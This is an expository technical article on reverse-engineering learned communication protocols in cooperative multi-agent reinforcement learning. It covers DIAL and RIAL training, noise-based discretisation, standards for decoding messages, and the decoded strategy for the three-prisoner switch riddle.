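# Reverse-Engineering Learned Communication Protocols in Cooperative Multi-Agent Benchmarks

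## What a learned protocol is and what it takes to decode one

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Here, each agent is a decision-maker in a team, controlled by a neural network that sees only part of the situation. If the team has a shared reward and a channel (a route by which one agent's output reaches another as input), training can produce a signalling system that no programmer wrote. The messages may be single bits, symbols from a small alphabet or vectors of real numbers. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) describes the best-known designs: CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors; DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), which trains messages by passing gradients from receiver to sender; and TarMAC (targeted multi-agent communication),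 in which each receiver uses attention to weight the messages it receives.

Nothing in this kind of training makes the messages readable, so anyone who wants to know what they mean has to decode them afterwards. The reasons for decoding them are mostly practical. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, cited human monitoring as a reason, since people who understand the messages can find faults, judge performance and decide how far to trust the team. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add another, finding biases that a network has picked up in training. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) favors hand-designed protocols in high-stakes deployments because people must be able to diagnose communication failures there. Another reason is curiosity about language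 itself. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, hoped that artificial protocols would help answer old questions such as why language uses discrete units.

### The setting

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates it with two robots on a grid that must meet as soon as possible and whose moves sometimes fail. The state of the world is the pair of positions, but each robot observes only its own coordinates, so neither knows the full state.

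The notation here follows *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024). At each step, the world is in some state $s$ and every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ moves the world to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, and the team receives one shared reward, $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Each agent then receives a private observation $o_i$, and the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ has probability $O(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, s')$. The team aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the episode, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 may shrink later rewards. One observation is rarely enough to act on, so an agent's policy $\pi_i$ takes the agent's history $h_i$ as input, which is everything it has observed, received and done so far.

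Modeling communication also requires a set $M_i$ of messages that agent $i$ can send. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, separate messages from ordinary actions. A message changes the information teammates have but does not change the world. Foerster and colleagues adopt the same separation, so in their tasks a message has no direct effect on the reward. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

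Foerster and colleagues point out that communication is useful only when there are several agents and each sees only part of the state. A lone agent has nobody to inform. If every agent sees the whole state, each can work out the best joint action and carry out its own share of it without exchanging messages.

Even then there may be nothing to decode. If messages are free, instantaneous, noiseless and large enough to hold an observation, the best policy is for every agent to send everything it sees at every step. Pynadath and Tambe proved that free communication also makes planning easier, reducing the problem of finding an optimal team policy from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, or roughly from doubly exponential to singly exponential time. An interesting code appears when the channel is too small to carry a full observation. Channel size is usually measured in bits, and $k$ bits distinguish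 $2^k$ messages. An agent with one bit and ten things to report has to leave something out, and a decoder has to work out what was omitted.

Messages can also be redundant. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained pairs of simulated robots in which only one partner could see the target and the other had to act on it. When two humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, teams with no channel succeeded 99.9% of the time, because each could feel where the other was heading. In another task, an aerial observer had to guide a ground vehicle that it could not touch. Teams with learned 2-bit messages succeeded 98.3% of the time, while trained teams without messages never did, although a scripted controller without a channel succeeded 24.2% of the time.

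### What the agents have to learn

A protocol is a pair of mappings. The sender maps its history to a message, $h_i \mapsto m_i$, and the receiver maps that message and its own history to an action, $(m_i, h_j) \mapsto a_j$. The definition includes the receiver's mapping because a message that nobody acts on communicates nothing, though many papers use "protocol" for the sender's mapping alone.

These mappings are learned by neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Backpropagation works backwards from the network's output to compute how a small change in each parameter would change the error. These sensitivities together form the gradient, and training moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because histories grow longer with each step, agents usually have recurrent memory. The network carries an internal vector from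 one step to the next, updates it with each new observation and message, and bases its actions on that vector instead of the full history.

Q-learning trains an estimate $Q(h, a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ at history $h$ if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. When the agent has received reward $r$ and arrived at history $h'$, the learner computes a target $y$, which is that reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action $b$, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

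$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h', b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(h, a) = (1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(h, a) + \alpha\, y$$

Here $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so that an action followed by a high total reward becomes more likely. Either method can treat sending a message as another kind of action.

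Teams allow two further shortcuts. With parameter sharing, all agents use copies of one network and differ only in their inputs, which typically include each agent's index number. With centralised training and decentralised execution, agents may exchange information and gradients while they learn, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives.

The central difficulty is still that neither half of a protocol is useful until it fits the other. If one agent sends a useful message and its partner does not act on it correctly, no reward follows and training discourages the sender from trying again. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting trap, in which the speaker emits random symbols, the listener ignores them, and near that point neither may have much to gain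 by changing. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium* (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Eccles and colleagues tested a speaker that saw one handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who saw another digit and had to name the sum. In 50 runs of plain reinforcement learning, no team learned to use the channel. With an extra training term that pushed the speaker to vary its symbols with what it saw, 98% of runs did.

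One might suspect that the channels in such failures are simply too small. Chauhan and Bera tested this with two robot arms that handled a shared object, and gave a scripted sender and a learned sender the same 2 bits per decision. The scripted sender's teams succeeded 93.6% of the time over 25 runs. The learned sender's teams managed 56.2%, statistically no better than silence at 49.4%. When the learner started out with a partner already trained to respond to the scripted code, success rose to 85.7%. That start also supplied trained movement skills and doubled the total training, so the listener does not deserve credit for the whole gain. But two bits were plainly enough, and what the cold-started teams failed at was finding a protocol. (All of this used one family of learning algorithm, so another might search better.)

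Each training run also produces a different protocol. In the aerial-observer task, agents trained together succeeded in 98.0% of episodes. When Chauhan and Bera paired a sender from one run with a receiver from another, success fell to 14.4%, and none of the symbol relabellings they tried recovered more than about a quarter of the loss. A decoding therefore describes one trained team, and another run of the same program needs its own.

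### Four standards of decoding

"We worked out what the messages mean" can be a much stronger claim in one case than in another, and an invented example helps separate the possibilities. A scout and an opener play two rounds. In each round, a parcel is behind the left or right door with equal probability, independently of the other round. The scout sees where the parcel is and sends one bit. The opener, who cannot see the parcel, opens one door and finds out whether the parcel is there. The team earns a point for each parcel found. Without messages, the team averages 1 point out of 2. A team that can see the true state (an oracle) scores 2.

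Suppose training settles on this code. In round one, 1 means left and 0 means right. In round two, 1 means "same door as before" and 0 means "the other door". The team scores 2 every time.

The weakest standard is a label that correlates with a message. An observer who pools both rounds will find that when the scout sends 1, the parcel is on the left three times out of four, and may conclude that 1 means left. Published labels can be about this weak. In Treasure Hunt, a game by Eccles and colleagues in which a "finder" signals to a "collector" which of four tunnels holds treasure, the clearest symbol in a typical successful run coincided with treasure in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. More than one label can also fit the same code. In the aerial-observer task, the learned code tracked the sector of the goal and the direction the vehicle had to steer about equally well, so either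 label would have looked right on its own.

A table that predicts messages from histories requires more. The scout has six possible histories (two sights in round one and four sequences of sights by round two), and a table with a row for each predicts every bit without error. The table shows that "1 means left" is wrong, since the same sight in round two can produce either bit. Such tables are feasible only when there are few histories. Lowe and colleagues observed that researchers could draw a full tree of the agents' policies for the prisoners-and-switch riddle, whereas papers on larger games tended to show some messages and inputs that often occurred together. By Amato's count, four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps of history have about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ possible joint policies, even without a communication channel.

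Even a perfect table of what the scout sends does not describe how the opener uses it. The next standard is a rule that covers sender and receiver together, and Lowe and colleagues showed why it matters. They trained pairs of agents on simple payoff games in which each could send a symbol before acting. The symbols carried information about the sender's own next action (0.202 on their measure, in the smallest games). When they retrained the agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, the figure was still 0.198, even though the partner could not have been using the messages. The correlation arose because one network computed both the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message. With separate networks, the figure dropped to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when messages depend on what the sender sees or does,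 and positive listening when messages change what the receiver does.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a "relatively weak" requirement, since it holds if at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour. In the parcel game, the score alone proves that it holds, because the opener has no other source of information. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that in tasks where messages are helpful but not essential, the first thing to check is whether the agents use them at all. A two-sided rule has to state how the opener responds to each message: in round one, left on 1 and right on 0; in round two, stay on 1 and switch on 0.

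"Stay" could mean that the opener repeats *the door it opened* or that it returns to *the door where the parcel was*. In ordinary play these are always the same door, so both rules predict every action, and either one scores the full 2 points when played in place of the network. Telling them apart requires an intervention, which means changing a message by hand and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes as the decoding predicts. If the scout's first bit is flipped, the opener goes to the wrong door and finds nothing.

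| Parcel in rounds 1 and 2 | Bits sent | Doors opened in ordinary play | First bit flipped, opener goes by its own last door | First bit flipped, opener goes by the parcel's last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1, 1 | left, left | right, right | right, left |
| left, right | 1, 0 | left, right | right, left | right, right |
| right, left | 0, 0 | right, left | left, right | left, left |
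| right, right | 0, 1 | right, right | left, left | left, right |

An opener that goes by its own last door now misses both parcels, while one that goes by the parcel's last place misses only the first. So the highest standard has two parts. The first is a complete decoding, meaning a stated rule that gives what the sender sends and how the receiver responds for every history that can occur, and that earns the network's reward when played in its place. The second is that the rule's predictions hold under interventions. The rule must be stated because a second neural network trained to imitate the first might earn the same reward without helping anyone understand the protocol.

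Cutting the channel to see whether the score falls can mislead. Lowe and colleagues caution that a network may fail on an all-zero message only because it never saw one in training, even if the real messages held nothing useful. Swapping one familiar symbol for another is safer. In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues replaced the finder's messages from step 100 on with a constant stream of the symbol most strongly tied to one tunnel. In the typical run, the collector reached that tunnel in 36.1 steps on average, against 100.6 when they left the messages alone. This is good evidence that the symbol steers the collector the way its label suggests. The experiment doesn't provide a rule for the other symbols that a person could follow in place of the network, so on this scale Treasure Hunt has a well-tested label but not yet a complete decoding.

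## How differentiable inter-agent learning turns continuous signals into bits

A protocol is easiest to decode when each message is a single bit, because only two messages need explaining. But bits are hard to train with backpropagation, which relies on small changes, because a bit can only flip. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar et al., 2025) describes two options. Agents can treat messages as discrete actions, which fit a discrete channel but make learning inefficient and often lead to a worse policy. They can instead use real numbers, which let gradients flow from receiver to sender but can't be sent through that channel.

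Foerster and colleagues introduced two methods in 2016. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats the message as another action that agents learn by trial and error. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) uses real-valued messages during training and switches to bits afterward.

### Two ways to train a message

In RIAL, each agent runs a recurrent Q-network that takes in the agent's observation, the messages it has just received, its memory, and its own last action and message. The network outputs one reward estimate for each environment action and one for each possible message. The agent picks an action and a message separately, each time taking the option with the highest estimate, except for a 5% chance of picking at random. Because the agent picks them separately, the network needs only $|U| + |M|$ outputs for $|U|$ actions and $|M|$ messages, instead of $|U| \times |M|$.

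The agents learn both lists by Q-learning. Foerster and colleagues disabled experience replay, the standard technique of retraining a network on stored episodes, because old episodes show partners behaving in ways they have since abandoned. Agents may share parameters, but no gradient passes between them, so the sender learns whether a message helped only from the team's reward.

DIAL keeps the body of this network and changes the second output. The network, which Foerster and colleagues call a C-Net, still produces a reward estimate for each environment action, and the agent still picks from those. In place of message estimates it produces a real number $m$ for each bit the channel can carry. (Sixteen possible messages therefore take four outputs, where RIAL needs sixteen.) Nobody picks anything here. The number goes straight into a small component called the discretise/regularise unit,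 or DRU, which works differently in training and in execution:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}\big(\mathcal N(m, \sigma)\big) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ else } 0 & \text{in execution} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal N(m, \sigma)$ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\text{Logistic}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the sender outputs 3 and the noise is zero, the receiver gets 0.95 in training and 1 in execution.

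In training, then, the receiver's input is a smooth function of the sender's output, and the two networks behave like one long network with a narrow waist. Let $L$ be the receiver's squared error, meaning the squared gap between its reward estimate and the Q-learning target. The chain rule carries that error back to the sender's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat m} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

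The first factor is how much the receiver's error changes when the incoming message increases slightly, and the last is how much each of the sender's parameters affects its output. The middle factor is the slope of the DRU, $\hat m (1 - \hat m)$, which is 0.25 when the noisy signal is at 0 and below 0.01 when it is at 5. So the gradient moves signals near 0 much more than signals far from it. The execution rule would not work for training, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.

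Messages can also have delayed effects. A message at step $t$ may change what its receiver sends at step $t+1$, which may change a third agent's error later on. DIAL therefore works backwards from the end of the episode, and keeps for each message a running total $\mu_t$ of its effect on all later errors:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{\text{receivers}} \left( \frac{\partial L_{t+1}}{\partial \hat m_t} + \mu_{t+1} \frac{\partial \hat m_{t+1}}{\partial \hat m_t} \right)$$

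The first term is the message's effect on the receiver's next estimate, and the second is its later effect through the receiver's own next message. The second term lets a sender learn to transmit something that becomes useful only several steps later. Multiplying $\mu_t$ by the last two factors of the chain rule gives the sender's update.

### Why trial and error can leave the sender with nothing to learn from

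Foerster and colleagues explain the advantage of gradients with a game small enough to work by hand. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and agent 2 sees a random bit $s_2$. Agent 1 sends one bit, agent 2 chooses an action $a_2$, which is 1 or 2, and the reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a_2}$$

The reward is $+1$ if the three numbers add up to an even number and $-1$ otherwise. Agent 2 can earn $+1$ every time if it knows $s_1$, but can only average $0$ if it doesn't.

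Suppose there is no protocol yet and agent 2 acts at random. Under RIAL, agent 1 has an estimate $Q(s_1, m_1)$ for each message, starting at 0. Whichever bit it sends, $+1$ and $-1$ follow equally often, so its expected error is

$$\mathbb E[\Delta Q(s_1, m_1)] = Q(s_1, m_1) - \mathbb E[r] = 0 - 0$$

for every message. Single episodes jostle the estimates, but nothing pushes them consistently in one direction. This is the babbling trap in its purest form.

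Now take DIAL. Agent 2's network starts with random weights, so its reward estimates depend slightly on the incoming number even before that number means anything. Look at the cases where $s_2 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2$, and suppose the estimate there rises a little as the message rises. If $s_1 = 0$, the reward is $+1$ and the estimate, near 0, was too low. A larger message would have made the error smaller, so the gradient pushes up the number that agent 1 sends on seeing 0. If $s_1 = 1$, the reward is $-1$, the estimate was too high, and the gradient pushes down the number that agent 1 sends on seeing 1. The rewards still average to zero, but the pushes act on the sender's outputs for two different observations and drive them apart. In symbols, leaving out a constant factor, the expected update direction is

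$$\mathbb E[\nabla \theta] = \mathbb E\left[ \big( Q(s_2, m_1, a_2) - r \big)\, \frac{\partial Q(s_2, m_1, a_2)}{\partial m}\, \frac{\partial m_1(s_1)}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

where the sign of the reward multiplies terms that themselves depend on what each agent saw and did, so the positive and negative cases no longer cancel. (They would if agent 2's initial sensitivities balanced exactly across its four combinations of $s_2$ and $a_2$, which random weights make very unlikely.) After that the process feeds itself. Once the two numbers differ a little, agent 2 can lower its error by relying on the difference, and its greater sensitivity strengthens the push on agent 1.

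The 2016 experiments fit this account. In the prisoners-and-switch riddle with three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both reached the optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared parameters did so much sooner than RIAL. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that did not share parameters did no better than agents without a switch for signaling. In a game where two agents have to tell each other a handwritten digit one bit at a time, DIAL reached optimal performance but RIAL failed to learn.

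Training the channel by gradient doesn't always work better than RIAL. Chauhan and Bera reimplemented both approaches in 2026 with a policy-gradient learner in place of Q-learning, and gave each 2 bits per decision. In a task where an aerial observer guides a ground vehicle, RIAL succeeded 99.8% of the time and the DRU 99.1%, which is no real difference. On the harder two-arm task, RIAL reached 69.1% and did better than no communication, which their own gradient-trained channel had not done. The hand example shows that RIAL can stall where DIAL makes progress, but in a harder task a gradient doesn't always lead to a good protocol.

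### What the noise is for

*When to Communicate* (2026) reasonably credits DIAL's discrete symbols with making its protocols more interpretable, but the threshold alone does not produce that discreteness.

When $\sigma = 0$, agents can tell $m = 0.1$, $m = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$ apart, because the receiver's network gets a different input for each and nothing in training discourages agents from using all three. In execution, the threshold turns all three into 1, so the receiver no longer gets the messages it learned to act on. A table of the bits sent in execution would therefore accurately record a protocol that no longer works.

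Noise during training makes small differences between signals unreliable. With $\sigma = 2$, a signal of $m = 1$ lands on the wrong side of zero 31% of the time, compared with 0.6% for $m = 5$. To communicate reliably, the sender therefore has to move its outputs away from zero, some far up and others far down. Foerster and colleagues plotted the outputs for the switch riddle. Without noise, the outputs stayed bunched around zero, but with $\sigma = 2$ they separated into two clusters over 5,000 epochs of training. The threshold then falls between the clusters, so the bit preserves nearly everything the receiver had learned to use. This made it possible to draw the three-prisoner strategy as a small decision tree.

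The effect was seen before DIAL, in a 2005 experiment where a sender guided a receiver to a goal with two continuous signals. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes the results. Without noise, the signals looked irregular, although the receiver still reached the goal in one step from anywhere. With noise, they became almost binary, and the pair settled on a 2-bit code. Both teams solved the task, so the score alone would not have shown which code a person could read.

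Noise slows training. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016) reports that agents learned faster, and could learn more, when the noise started low and increased than when it was constant. The agents trained with increasing noise still ended up with discrete symbols.

### How much fits through the channel

Foerster and colleagues estimate how much noise is enough from the width of the logistic function. Its output rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its input goes from about $-4.6$ to $4.6$. Outside that range, the curve is so flat that different inputs look the same to the receiver. They round the usable width to 10. Two signals are unlikely to be confused if they are about six standard deviations apart, since nearly all of the noise around each one stays within three. With $\sigma = 2$, the required gap is 12, which is more than the usable width.

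The channel therefore has room for about two values and certainly not three. The two can sit at $-6$ and $6$, slightly outside the usable range, because each only has to be distinguishable from the other. Noise would push a third value at 0 more than halfway towards one of its neighbours 13% of the time. The paper has "two bits" here, which would be four values. This is almost certainly a mistake for "two values", because the same appendix concludes a few lines later that the channel effectively carries one bit.

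Foerster and colleagues also give a more exact version, based on the probability density of the received message $\hat m$ for a given signal $m$. The formula as printed appears to contain slips: $\sigma$ sits inside a square root, a factor of 2 is missing from the exponent, and a reversed sign would send positive signals towards 0. The standard result for a bell curve passed through a logistic function is

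$$P(\hat m \mid m) = \frac{1}{\sigma \sqrt{2\pi}\; \hat m (1 - \hat m)} \exp\left( -\frac{\big( \ln \frac{\hat m}{1 - \hat m} - m \big)^2}{2 \sigma^2} \right)$$

Their test counts two signals as distinguishable if the ranges of $\hat m$ where each has a density above 0.1 do not overlap. With this formula and $\sigma = 2$, signals near $-4.1$ and $4.1$ just pass. The gap between them is smaller than six standard deviations but still takes up nearly the whole usable range, so the channel again carries two values, or one bit.

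By the same arithmetic, a channel with less noise, $\sigma = 0.5$, requires a gap of only 3, so four values fit, for example $-4.5$, $-1.5$, $1.5$ and $4.5$. A channel meant to carry one bit can then carry two during training.

### Over-encoding

Whether agents use that spare capacity depends on how much it raises their reward. Foerster and colleagues tested this with the digit game, using five noise levels from 0 to 2 and episodes of two to five steps. Each step except the last delivers one bit, so the agents had between one and four bits to describe one of ten digits. After training, the researchers divided the agents' score with binary messages by their score with noisy continuous messages. A ratio below 1 means that the threshold destroyed information the agents relied on.

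At $\sigma = 0.5$, the ratio was about 0.7 when the agents had one bit and above 1 when they had four. Four bits make sixteen codes, more than enough for ten digits, so squeezing extra values into each message gains nothing. The agents do best by moving every signal out to the flat ends of the curve, where noise hardly matters. With one bit the temptation is real. Two distinguishable messages let a partner guess at most two digits in ten correctly, and four messages raise that to four in ten. A team that fully exploited four values in training would lose half its score at the threshold, so a ratio of 0.7 looks like partial exploitation. (Ratios above 1 are less mysterious than they sound, since execution removes the noise that spoils some messages in training.)

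The agents over-encoded without noise, and enough noise prevented this even where over-encoding would have raised the training score. The right $\sigma$ therefore depends on the task, and Foerster and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results on the digit game and 2 elsewhere. The ratio is a quick first check for anyone decoding a DIAL team's messages. If it is well below 1, the bits keep only part of a richer code, and a table of them will not explain the training score.

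### Other ways to make a bit

The DRU still leaves a mismatch, because receivers practise on fractions and then have to act on bits. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared it with four alternatives inside the same DIAL set-up, over five runs each. The simplest is the straight-through estimator. It sends a hard bit during training too, and computes gradients as if the threshold had passed the signal on unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax treats the signal as the odds of sending a 1 and sends a softened random draw, and it has a straight-through version that sends the hard draw. The last unit, ST-DRU, adds Gaussian noise and then sends a hard bit, but uses the gradient of the ordinary DRU. (It already appears in an earlier comparison, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication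 Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).)

The scores below are averages over the last tenth of training, and higher is better. The two landmark tasks use a version of DIAL with a central critic, a network that takes every agent's action as input during training and estimates each agent's contribution.

| Task | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
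| Five agents judge whether they all hold the same number out of 256 (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 |
| Ten agents judge the same with two possible numbers, on a channel that flips bits (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 |
| A speaker directs one listener to a landmark | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 |
| A speaker directs several listeners (about −30 is possible without communication) | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 |

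The first row shows that noise slows learning. Straight-through teams came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while teams with noisy units began to improve only after 15,000 and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best. Vanneste and colleagues traced the delay to the size of the senders' signals. At first these are small, so the noise determines which bit is sent and the receiver has nothing to learn from. Rewards started to rise when the signals grew. Straight-through senders didn't need large signals, and theirs stayed below 0.5 on average, compared with roughly 1.8 for the DRU. Chauhan and Bera saw a similar delay with a channel that replaces each message with the nearest of four learned vectors. For about the first 2 million steps their agents used only one of the four, but success rose from 38% to 98% by 13 million steps. Someone who inspects a protocol too early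 may therefore find nothing to decode.

The second row shows the benefit of the DRU's noise. Each agent had three bits to report one of two numbers, and half the time the channel flipped one of the bits at random. Straight-through teams did about as well as guessing because, as a plot of their messages shows, they sent the same word for both numbers. DRU teams chose two words that remained distinguishable after any single flip. Three-bit words do so only if they differ in all three places, as 000 and 111 do, so the sender's whole rule fits in a two-row table. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that the DRU's noise helps here by making senders try different messages, which the straight-through method never does.

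They recommend ST-DRU because it was the only unit that did not fail on any task. Its success has not carried over well to other work so far. On Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task, ST-DRU teams succeeded 48.6% of the time, no better than silent teams. Other groups have combined noise and discretisation differently. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* adds Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.5 to a Gumbel-softmax channel to make its symbols more discrete.

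Kapoor and colleagues extend a more radical fix, differentiable discrete communication learning, in which sender and receiver share the same random noise. Suppose the channel divides signals into bins of width 0.25, the sender's signal is 0.60 and the shared noise is 0.05. The sender adds the noise to get 0.65, which falls in bin 2 (counting from 0), and sends the integer 2. The receiver takes the centre of that bin, 0.625, subtracts the same 0.05 and recovers 0.575. Across many draws, the recovered value equals the original plus a random error that does not depend on the signal, so gradients pass through unbiased although every message is discrete. However, the messages may be harder to decode. A signal of 0.74 is sent as 2 or 3 depending on the noise, so an integer has no fixed meaning to anyone who lacks the shared random numbers. Because the receiver subtracts the noise, the noise also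 does not force signals into separate clusters as it does in DIAL.

DIAL is still in use. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) used it to train agents to defend a simulated computer network. Each agent defended one subnetwork and exchanged one-bit messages with the others. In the largest network the team's average score was −26.4, compared with −43.4 for QMIX, which trains agents on the global state and gives them no messages. Longer messages did not help. The bit's contribution is hard to isolate because receiving a message also let an agent take an investigative action that otherwise required a visible threat. In the simpler games, Contractor and colleagues saw agents use the bit to warn of port scans but found no consistent communication strategy.

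## The strategy decoded from the three-prisoner switch riddle

In the switch riddle, a warden puts one hundred prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, perhaps the same one as the day before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may flip the switch, and may announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The warden frees everyone if the announcement is true and executes everyone if it is false. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the switch. In *One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu report finding no reference to the puzzle from before 2001.

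In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) turned the riddle into a learning task with three or four prisoners. To keep the computation manageable, they limited an episode to $T = 4n - 6$ days for $n$ prisoners, or 6 days for three and 10 for four. Each day, an agent observes whether it is in the room and, if so, whether the switch is on. The agent in the room can choose "On", "Off", "None" (leave the switch alone) or "Tell" (make the announcement). The others can only wait. "Tell" ends the episode and earns the team +1 if all the prisoners have visited the room and −1 if they have not. If time runs out first, the team gets 0.

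That paper appeared in February 2016. In May, Foerster and colleagues used the riddle again to test DIAL, this time modelling the switch as a one-bit message. The visitor chooses between "None" and "Tell" and also sends a bit, which only the next day's visitor receives. To leave the switch as it was, a visitor has to send the bit it received.

These rewards make the task slightly different from the riddle. The prisoners in the riddle want to be certain, but a team that maximises its average reward should take a gamble that is more likely to pay off than not. This difference matters a good deal with four prisoners but not with three, because a team of three can be certain every time it announces.

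Researchers still use the task as a small test. *JaxMARL* (2023), a collection of multi-agent environments and algorithms, includes it as a debugging tool with the same rewards. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021) uses the three-agent version, along with a harder one in which the agents must first gather at one end of a bridge.

### The textbook solution and the scores to beat

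People who solve the puzzle usually appoint one prisoner as the counter. Every other prisoner turns the light on once, the first time they find it off, and otherwise does nothing. Only the counter turns it off. Each time the counter finds the light on, one more prisoner has been in the room, so on the $(n-1)$th such visit the counter can safely announce that all $n$ prisoners have been there.

The method is reliable but slow. Song, in *100 Prisoners and A light Bulb*, works out the average by adding up the waits. With three prisoners, one of the two non-counters has to come first, which takes 1.5 days on average. The counter then has to come (3 days), then the remaining non-counter (3 days), then the counter again (3 days), for a total of 10.5. In general the average is

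$$n(n-1) + n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which gives 19.3 days for four prisoners and about 10,418 for a hundred. The non-counters can sometimes work out the answer sooner from what they have seen, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues calculate that with three prisoners one of them beats the counter half the time. But the learning task allows only 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four, so a team that relied on the counter would usually run out of time.

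The three-prisoner task is small enough to work out exactly how much. There are $3^6 = 729$ equally likely sequences of visitors over six days. For each prisoner, 64 sequences leave that prisoner out. Subtracting 64 three times removes the three sequences with only one visitor twice each, so they have to go back in once:

$$729 - 3 \times 64 + 3 = 540$$

All three prisoners visit in 540 of the 729 possible six-day sequences. In the other 189, no prisoner can truthfully announce that everyone has visited, so the oracle score is $540/729 = 0.741$. The counter strategy finishes in only 122 sequences and scores 0.167.

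Guessing does better than that. The February paper's simple baseline was "tell on last day", where the visitor on day 6 always announces. It is right 540 times and wrong 189 times, so it averages $351/729 = 0.481$, or 65% of the oracle score. A day-6 visitor who remembers being there on four or five of the previous days knows that the other two cannot both have been in the room. If that visitor keeps quiet, the score rises to $384/729$, or 71% of the oracle score, without anyone using the switch. A team that only just beats "tell on last day" may therefore not be communicating.

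### What the training showed

The February method, deep distributed recurrent Q-networks (DDRQN), was a forerunner of RIAL and DIAL. It uses recurrent Q-learning, shares one network among all agents, gives each agent its own last action as an input, and omits experience replay. With three prisoners, its average score over ten runs matched the oracle score.

Foerster and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Agents with separate networks essentially could not learn the task. Agents without their last action as input did not do substantially better than "tell on last day", and agents trained with replay never reached the optimal score, even after 50,000 episodes.

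The researchers also trained a team with the switch disabled. For about 3,500 episodes it did as well as the normal team. After that the normal team scored higher, and at about the same point it began to beat "tell on last day". This is good evidence that the normal team used the switch, and it shows roughly when the agents began to do so. Since the other team trained without a working switch from the start, the loss of a familiar signal cannot explain its lower score.

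### The decision tree

To learn how the agents used the switch, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes from the trained DDRQN team and built a decision tree from them. Three months later they did the same for DIAL and found the same code. The table below gives DIAL's tree. The last column, added here, shows how many different prisoners have been in the room by the end of the visit.

| Day | Has the visitor been before? | Switch on arrival | What the visitor does | Different visitors so far |
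|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ignored | Sets it On | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Ignored | Sets it Off | 1 |
| 2 | No | Ignored | Sets it On | 2 |
| 3 or later | Yes | Either | Leaves it alone | No change |
| 3 or later | No | Off | Sets it On | 2 |
| 3 or later | No | On | Tells | 3 |

Suppose the warden picks prisoner 3, then 2, then 3 again, then 1. Prisoner 3 turns the light on. Prisoner 2 is new, so the light stays on. Prisoner 3 returns and leaves it on. On day 4, prisoner 1 comes for the first time, finds the light on, and correctly announces that all three prisoners have visited the room.

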